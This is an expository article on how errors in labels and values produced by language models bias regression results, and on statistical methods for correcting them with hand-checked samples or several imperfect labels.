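Random error does more harm in X than in Y. Suppose the analyst wants to explain vaccination rates by the share of clinics with a working refrigerator, and the table contains X + u, where the error u is unrelated to everything else. The true slope is then multiplied by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(u)).

If the true shares have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the factor is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. A true increase of 0.50 points in vaccination for each point of refrigeration then appears as 0.40. The errors spread the districts out along the refrigeration axis without changing their vaccination rates, so the fitted line is flatter. Adding more districts doesn't correct this, because it only narrows the confidence interval around 0.40.

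*When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) revisits a study of political risk that used BERT, an older language model, to classify more than 418,000 exchanges between investors and firms. Correcting for errors in the resulting risk index made the estimated effect on firms' responses to government policy larger without changing its sign, as the formula predicts for random error.

Errors from a language model are often systematic. If Y = α + βX + ε, where ε covers everything else that affects vaccination, the expected slope is

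[β(Var(X) + Cov(X, u)) + Cov(u, ε)] / [Var(X) + Var(u) + 2Cov(X, u)].

A model that tends to give typical values overstates low values and understates high ones, so Cov(X, u) is negative and the slope can come out too steep. If the model halves every district's distance from the average, the slope doubles, because the same difference in vaccination now corresponds to half the difference in refrigeration.

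The term Cov(u, ε) can create a relationship where none exists. If the request includes the vaccination rates, a model may fill in that districts with low rates lack refrigerators, and the regression then finds a relationship that the model assumed. Multiple imputation also uses the outcome to fill an explanatory variable, but it estimates their relationship from the rows where both are known. An analyst can check for this problem by having the model fill the values once with the outcome column and once without it, then comparing the results.

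Averaging over several prompts and models reduces random error. Camuffo and colleagues expect most of the remaining error to be the kind that shrinks a slope, which standard methods can correct. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) point out in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that a perfectly stable measure can give the same wrong coefficient on every run.

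### Yes-or-no labels

The error in a yes-or-no variable always depends on the true value, because a true "yes" can only change to "no" and a true "no" only to "yes". When the label is an explanatory variable and its errors are otherwise random, the estimated gap between the "yes" and "no" groups is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a is the share of "yes" labels that are wrong and b is the share of "no" labels that are wrong. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) traces this result to Aigner (1973).

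Suppose 100 of 1,000 districts have a mobile clinic, and their child vaccination rate is 10 percentage points higher than that of the other districts. A model misses 20 of the 100 and wrongly assigns a mobile clinic to 45 other districts. Its accuracy is 93.5%, but 45 of its 125 "yes" labels (36%) and 20 of its 875 "no" labels (2.3%) are wrong. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives about 0.62, so the 10-point gap appears to be 6.2 points. Rare characteristics are especially vulnerable because mislabeling even a small share of the many districts without the characteristic can add a large share of wrong entries to the small group labeled as having it.

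Farahat analysed 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a small language model had labelled as remote or not. A regression on the model's labels put remote pay about 9% above pay for comparable on-site jobs. After Farahat corrected the labels with a human-reviewed sample, the difference was about 15%. In 200 resamples of the data, the 95% interval from the uncorrected labels never contained the corrected value.

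The model missed 55% of the remote postings, and the missed ones paid about 8% more than those it caught. They tended to be longer postings that mentioned remote work only once. About two-thirds of the bias came from which postings the model missed and a third from how many it missed. The usual check of postings labelled remote would not have revealed the problem, because nearly all of them really were remote, so an analyst also needs to check the "no" labels.

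Random errors also shrink effects when the outcome is a yes-or-no label. If the correct label is "yes" for 60% of one group and 30% of another, and a model flips 15% of all labels at random, the measured shares of "yes" become 57% and 36%, and the gap falls from 30 points to 21.

### Similar scores, different estimates

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared random and systematic errors in a simulation with 10,000 patients. The outcome was whether a patient's notes mentioned a side effect, and the true coefficient for a new drug was 1.0.

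| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mostly in patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects mostly in the comparison group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate of the three annotators produced the estimate closest to the drug's true effect. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more harmful.

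Real models also differ in which items they get wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of questions. Even among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

Yang and Wang had eight open models relabel the texts from two published studies. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils, in which human raters had scored the pupils' essays and the estimated effect was 0.44. The effect was positive and significant with every model's scores, but it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed most with the human raters didn't give the closest estimate. GPT-OSS-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the raters' scores, 0.73, but gave a smaller effect than Gemma-3-27B's scores, which had a correlation of 0.65.

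The second study asked whether Russian state television credits officials for good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The original labels, made by crowdworkers, showed a difference of about 0.24 in favour of good news. Some models reproduced this finding, but two of the eight, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, gave a difference with the opposite sign. Attribution in news items is often implicit, so some of the disagreement may reflect an unclear task. An analyst who relied on either model alone would still have reported the reverse of the published result.

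### The "LLM hacking" study

Two case studies can't show how often such errors occur. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this on a much larger scale. They use the term "LLM hacking" for any wrong statistical conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as detecting misinformation, judging the stance of a tweet and classifying party manifestos as left or right. Eighteen models, with at least five prompts per task, produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, for example in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion from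 model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

| Labels from | False positive | Missed effect | Reversed sign | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

False positives are a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, while misses and reversals are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show one. The overall risk weights the two groups equally. Even when a model's labels showed a real effect with the right sign, the estimated size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

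The risk ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. High accuracy lowered the risk on average but did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, a combination of model and prompt reached an F1 of 93% but still led to wrong conclusions for half the hypotheses.

Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable. When the human labels gave a p-value close to 0.05, the false-positive risk approached 70%. Some of this is unavoidable, because changing a few labels can move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 without changing the estimate much. The overall figure of 31% therefore includes some minor disagreements. But errors were also common far from the threshold, and reversed signs are hard to dismiss as borderline cases.

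Baumann and colleagues ran a regression to find out what predicts a wrong conclusion, and it explained 15% of the variation. Differences between tasks accounted for about a fifth of that explained part, labelling performance for 8%, the choice of model for 2.5%, and whether the prompt included examples or detailed instructions for about 0.1%. Better prompts may still help by improving labelling performance, which the regression counted separately.

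Individual results can change a lot even when the average effect is small. By choosing among the tested models and prompts, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, or for 70% of them using only the seven best models. Choosing among all the tested models and prompts, the researcher could also have hidden 98% of the real differences and reversed 68% of them.

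*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests a safeguard against deliberate selection. Researchers fix their prompt and analysis in advance, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. Of seven setups that had produced a false result on an existing model, six did not produce one on the next model. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the method doesn't remove errors that old and new models share.

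### What human labels added

Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without further correction, did little and left false-positive risks of 30% to 38%, when a valid test should have 5%. Discarding the model's labels and using 100 human labels reduced the risk to about 10%.

Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But their rate of missed real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than with uncorrected mixtures of the labels. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

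A low false-positive rate alone is not enough to recommend a method. Random labels had a false-positive rate of only 8% because they almost never showed any difference, real or not. When human labels were very scarce, adding labels from a strong model could still reduce the overall risk.

The human labels in this comparison were unusually clean because the researchers removed texts that annotators disagreed on. The models are from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models probably make fewer labelling errors, but the simulation by Yang and Wang shows why having fewer errors does not necessarily mean less bias.

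### Evidence on filled-in facts

Most of this evidence concerns labels for texts that the model could read. The algebra is the same for facts that the model fills in, but the measured rates, such as the 31% overall risk, may not apply to them. Few studies have directly measured how such facts affect an analysis.

In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), models prepared survey data for analysis. The data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same coefficients as the correct data in all six regressions. The worst model, Ministral 3 14B, produced plausible-looking data with scripts that ran without warnings, but a recoding error changed the estimated relationship between being in paid work at 19 and income at 32 from −£38.64 to £10.60. This was a programming error rather than an invented fact, but it was just as hard to see in the finished table.

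Studies with simulated participants are closer to hallucination, because the model supplies answers that nobody gave. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) summarises a replication by Cui and colleagues of 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

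*Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test for extracted facts. Six open models extracted data from 90 papers on intercropping, which means growing two crops together. The researchers then repeated a published analysis of whether crops use land more efficiently when their growing seasons overlap less. Data that people had extracted gave a slope of 0.290 (95% interval 0.166 to 0.413).

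With a single direct prompt, the data from all six models gave a positive slope. Five of the slopes were significant, but most of the six were too large. The closest estimate, 0.295, was almost exactly right, but its interval included zero, so an analyst could not have ruled out that there was no effect.

Random errors in the measure of overlap would have made the slopes smaller, so something else must have contributed. The errors may have been systematic, or the records complete enough for the analysis may have differed from the rest. Lu and colleagues count a value as hallucinated when the human record has no value there, but they also count every value in a surplus record this way. They didn't repeat the regression without those values, so it is unclear how much of the distortion came from invented facts and how much from misread or missing ones.

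## Correcting an analysis with a hand-checked sample

If people establish the true values for a random sample of records, an analyst can estimate how far the model's errors have moved a result and subtract that amount. This corrects an average or a slope, but most of the wrong values stay in the table, so a health ministry still couldn't use the table to identify the districts most in need.

### Correcting an average

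The general method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). For an average, it takes the model's average over all N records and adds the average of truth minus prediction in the n checked ones:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i),

where f is the model's value and Y the true one.

Suppose a model reads 10,000 notes from clinic visits and labels 62% of them "vaccine in stock". People check a random sample of 400 notes and find that the model wrongly answered yes for 9% of them and wrongly answered no for 4%. The model's figure for the sample is therefore 9 − 4 = 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the notes is 62 − 5 = 57%.

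The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N].

Here Var(Y − f) is 0.13 − 0.05² = 0.1275 and Var(f) is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356, so the margin is 3.6 points. The 400 checked notes alone would give a margin of 4.9 points, because the variance of the true answers is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.2451, almost twice Var(Y − f). Without the model, it would take about 720 checked notes to reach a margin of 3.6 points.

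Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the checked sample. Having the model label a million notes instead of 10,000 would lower the margin only to 3.5 points, while checking 800 notes instead of 400 would lower it to 2.7.

The same approach works for medians and regression slopes. In an earlier example, the model filled in typical values, which shrank the gap between well-documented and poorly documented districts from 30 points to 25. A large enough random check would show that the model's rates were about right in the well-documented districts and 5 points too high on average in the others, and the correction would bring the gap back to 30 points.

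The method makes no assumption about how the model errs, but the checked records must come from the same population as the rest, and the model's predictions must not depend on which records were checked or on their hand-checked values. If an analyst rewrites the prompt until the model does well on the 400 checked notes, the model will make fewer errors on those notes than on the others, and the correction will be too small. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) therefore advises keeping the checked sample out of prompt examples and training data.

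### Weighting the model's values

A poor model can make the corrected estimate worse than the checked sample alone. Suppose the model and the truth disagreed on 40% of the notes, and the model's overall estimate was still 5 points too high. Var(Y − f) would be about 0.40, compared with 0.2451 for the true answers, and the corrected estimate's margin of error would grow to 6.3 points.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight λ:

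estimate = (1/n) Σ Y_i + λ [(1/N) Σ f_j − (1/n) Σ f_i].

At λ = 1 this is the original method, and at λ = 0 it is the average of the checked sample. For an average, the best weight is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)].

For the good model, λ is 0.72 and the margin falls from 3.6 points to 3.4. For the poor one, λ is 0.17, so the estimate is based almost entirely on the hand labels, and the margin is 4.8 points, compared with 4.9 from the checked notes alone.

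*PPI++* says the resulting intervals always improve on those from hand labels alone, but its proof covers only large samples. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that in small samples, errors in estimating λ from the checked records add variance. With normally distributed data and an unlimited supply of unchecked records, weighting helps only if the correlation between prediction and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked records. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 checked records and 0.05 for 400. The poor model's predictions have a correlation of 0.17 with the truth, which is enough with 400 checks but probably not with 20.

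Using the same records to choose λ and to compute the estimate also introduces a small bias and tends to make intervals too narrow. Mani and colleagues analyse a remedy that splits the checked records in two, uses each half to choose λ for the other, and averages the two estimates. Splitting raises the threshold, which becomes 0.35 for 20 records. An analyst with very few checked records and no good reason to trust the model should use the hand labels alone.

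### Choosing which records to check

An analyst may want to check poorly documented districts more often than the rest. Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), allows this as long as the analyst sets each record's chance of being checked and keeps it above zero.

The method first trains a small prediction model on the checked records, using the language model's values and the other columns to predict the truth. It makes each prediction with a version trained on other records. If the column is the outcome of a regression, the corrected value for a record is

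g + (R/π)(Y − g),

where g is the prediction, π is the chance of a check, and R is 1 for checked records and 0 for the rest. For an explanatory variable, the method applies the same kind of correction to the equations that determine the regression's coefficients.

Suppose the predicted vaccination rate for Dunley is 84% and the chance of a check is 0.2. If nobody checks Dunley, its value stays at 84. If someone phones the district and learns that the rate is 52%, the corrected value is 84 + (52 − 84)/0.2 = −76. A vaccination rate can't be negative, but the average of the two possible values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × (−76) = 52, the true rate. Over many records, these corrections make the analysis right on average, however bad the predictions are.

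In tests on 18 text-labelling tasks, the method had low bias and its intervals had approximately the intended coverage. The guarantee assumes that the hand labels are correct, so if someone checks a value by phone and is given last year's figure, the method corrects towards that figure.

Confidence-driven inference uses the model's confidence to decide which texts people check. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024), the model labels each text and gives a probability that the label is right. As hand labels come in, a second model learns to predict the squared error of the first model's label from that probability. Each text's chance of being checked is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error.

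For example, suppose a model mislabels 4% of the 8,000 notes it labels confidently and 36% of the 2,000 it labels with doubt. The square roots of these error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so a doubtful note is three times as likely to be checked. Of 400 checks, about 229 go to confident notes and 171 to doubtful ones, compared with about 320 and 80 in a simple random sample. The variance due to checking falls by about a quarter, so the same precision takes about a quarter fewer checks.

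Gligorić and colleagues measured similar savings in studies of politeness, stance and media bias, where the method reduced the number of hand labels needed by more than 25%. The model's stated confidence tracked its accuracy in all three. When it doesn't, the estimate stays valid in large samples but can be less precise. A confident error is unlikely to be checked, and a record with a 1% chance of being checked counts 100 times if it is. The method's weight λ limits the harm from bad labels but can't undo a bad choice of records to check, so it seems wise to give every record a minimum chance of being checked.

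### When model labels improve on hand labels alone

These savings seem to conflict with the LLM hacking study, in which 1,000 hand labels alone gave a lower overall risk of wrong conclusions than any method that also used model labels. Dataset size may partly explain this. Baumann and colleagues' 13 million labels cover no more than about 3,900 texts per task on average, because every model labelled each text with several prompts. When 1,000 of those texts are already hand-labelled, model labels for the rest add little information. In the clinic example, the unweighted correction would have no advantage over using the 400 checked notes alone if there were only 800 other notes instead of 10,000.

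Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found with three recent models that the type of correction also matters. They drew small samples of human labels 2,000 times and measured the typical error in regression coefficients. They also compared recording only the model's top label with recording a probability for every label. The table gives the range across the three models, in percentage points. "Direct" is prediction-powered inference without weighting, and "learned" is design-based supervised learning.

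| | Hate speech, 300 hand labels | Protest type, 450 hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Direct, top label | 5.7–6.3 | 5.2–5.4 |
| Direct, probabilities | 4.8–5.8 | 4.4–4.5 |
| Learned, top label | 4.8–4.9 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Learned, probabilities | 4.7–4.8 | 4.1–4.3 |
| No correction, top label | 3.3–5.5 | 3.4–4.0 |
| No correction, probabilities | 3.8–5.2 | 3.5–4.1 |

Learned correction was better than hand labels alone in all six of these cases, while direct correction with top labels was better in none of them. An analyst with a few hundred hand labels and several thousand other texts can therefore gain from using a model, but only with a method that allows for the model's weaknesses.

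Uncorrected labels often did best here because the models' bias was smaller than the random error from a few hundred hand labels. This helps explain why corrected methods missed more real effects than uncorrected ones in the LLM hacking study. But on a third dataset, of news sentences classified as opinion or fact, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected probabilities had an error of 16.8 points, compared with 11.3 after learned correction. The analyst can't know which situation applies without checking some records.

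Using the model's probabilities instead of only its top labels reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3% to 21% with direct correction and by 1% to 4% with learned correction. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for 100 notes and 0.4 for another 100, and those probabilities are accurate. Recording only the top label gives 100 yeses and 100 noes, with 40 errors in each group, and the differences between the recorded and correct values have a variance of 0.40. Recording the probabilities lowers that variance to 0.24, which leaves less to correct with the checked sample. Without human correction, using probabilities reduced the error in only five of the nine combinations.

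### Looking for the errors that matter

A simple random sample can contain too few of the important errors. In Farahat's job postings, the bias came mainly from the remote jobs that the model missed. These made up about 7% of all postings, so a random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 of them. *Large Language Models*, an econometrics paper by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, corrects regressions using a simple random sample. This method is valid, but its precision here would depend on those 18 or so records.

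Farahat instead sorted the postings into ten cells according to how likely the model was to label them remote, given their industry, experience level and type of work. In each cell, he sampled separately from the postings labelled remote and those not labelled remote. After a pilot, he drew most of the second round of checks from groups that were large or where the errors' effect on the result varied most.

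This second round was important for the largest group, the 28,500 postings that the model had not labelled remote and that contained no remote keyword. The pilot sample from this group included no remote jobs, but it was so small that up to 3.3% of the group, or about 940 postings, could have been remote. After 336 readings with no remote jobs, the upper limit was 0.9%, or about 260 postings.

The people checking the sample shouldn't see the outcome. When the human reader could see salaries, the relationship between his remote labels and pay was about three times as steep as when salaries were hidden, although with 200 postings this is only suggestive. Salaries also need to be hidden carefully. An early attempt deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, which also removed the evidence of remote work in 6% to 12% of postings.

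Some postings gave no information about where the work was done. Farahat ran the analysis twice, once using the employer's own remote field for these postings and once counting them as not remote. The estimated pay difference was nearly the same both times, so this choice did not affect the conclusion.

The value of the model's labels again depended on their quality. In simulated audits that sampled each group roughly in proportion to its size, adding the original labels to the audited records did not make the estimated pay difference for remote jobs more precise. Treating any posting with the location "United States" as remote raised the share of remote jobs that the labels identified from 45% to 72%. Adding these improved labels increased precision about as much as making the audit 1.8 times as large.

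### Correcting without true values

True values can be expensive or impossible to get. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) instead uses three or more imperfect labels for each record, for example from different models. The method uses how often the models agree to estimate how often each one errs.

With three yes-or-no labels, there are eight possible patterns of answers, and their shares add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the true share of yeses and, for each model, the rate of yes answers among true yeses (t) and among true noes (u). The data are just enough to solve for them. The method then replaces each label L with

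(L − u)/(t − u).

If t is 0.9 and u is 0.2, a yes becomes 1.14 and a no becomes −0.29. These values average 1 over the true yeses and 0 over the true noes, as correct labels would. The full method combines the converted labels in pairs and threes, which makes it less sensitive to mistakes in the estimated rates.

The method depends on the models' errors being independent once the analyst accounts for the true label and the observed features of the text, such as its length or difficulty. Models trained on similar data may violate this assumption by making the same mistakes. If three models made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on every record, and the method would estimate an error rate of zero for all three.

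In a simulation with independent errors, 95% intervals from three labels contained the true value 95% of the time, compared with 2% for a majority vote of the same labels. In a test on 1,412 real complaints about Chinese officials, the three-label intervals had 86% coverage. Design-based supervised learning with 500 hand labels had 98% coverage, and single models without correction had 15% to 57%. Two of the three models in that test, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, came from the same family, so shared errors may partly explain why the three-label coverage was below 95%.

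Three labels provide just enough information to estimate the unknowns, so they can't be used to test the assumption. Four labels provide 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, which makes a test possible, and the analyst can also compare the results from different sets of three. If those results disagree, the assumption is probably wrong. It could still be wrong if they agree, because all the models may share the same error. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families, adding independent human labels even if they are imperfect, and collecting some true labels whenever there is serious doubt.

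### When nobody can establish the truth

Every method that uses hand labels needs some from each part of the table. Suppose a model fills in the vaccination rates of 1,000 districts. Its values are on average 1 percentage point too high in 800 well-documented districts and 20 points too high in 200 poorly documented ones. If people check only the well-documented districts, they will lower the overall average by 1 point, when the right correction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 points. The corrected average will still be 3.8 points too high, and more checks of the same kind will narrow its confidence interval without removing this error.

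Choosing districts at random from both groups doesn't help if the chance of obtaining a district's true value depends on that value. Suppose the model gives 80% for every poorly documented district, while half of them have a true rate of 70% and half 40%. An analyst phones a random sample, and four in five of the 70% districts answer but only one in five of the 40% districts do. The rates collected average 64%, so the correction lowers the model's 80% only to 64%, although the true average is 55%. The blanks in the checked sample are missing not at random, and weighting by province or number of clinics can remove only the part of the bias that those columns explain.

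Correction without true values also fails when no model has any information about a group of districts. The models then answer yes equally often for true yeses and true noes, so t equals u and the formula divides by zero. If all the models also default to the same typical value, their errors are far from independent.

The best remedy is to visit a random subset of the districts that didn't answer. If the analyst visits one in five of them and gets every figure, each visited district counts for five, and the analyst again knows each district's chance of being checked. If visits are impossible, the analyst can calculate limits. Suppose 57% of 8,000 checkable clinic notes are from clinics with vaccine in stock, and nobody can establish the answer for another 2,000. The share for all 10,000 is then between 45.6% (if none of the 2,000 are from clinics with stock) and 65.6% (if all are), before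 allowing for sampling error. A narrower range requires an assumption about those 2,000 notes, which the analyst can't test with the model or the checked sample.
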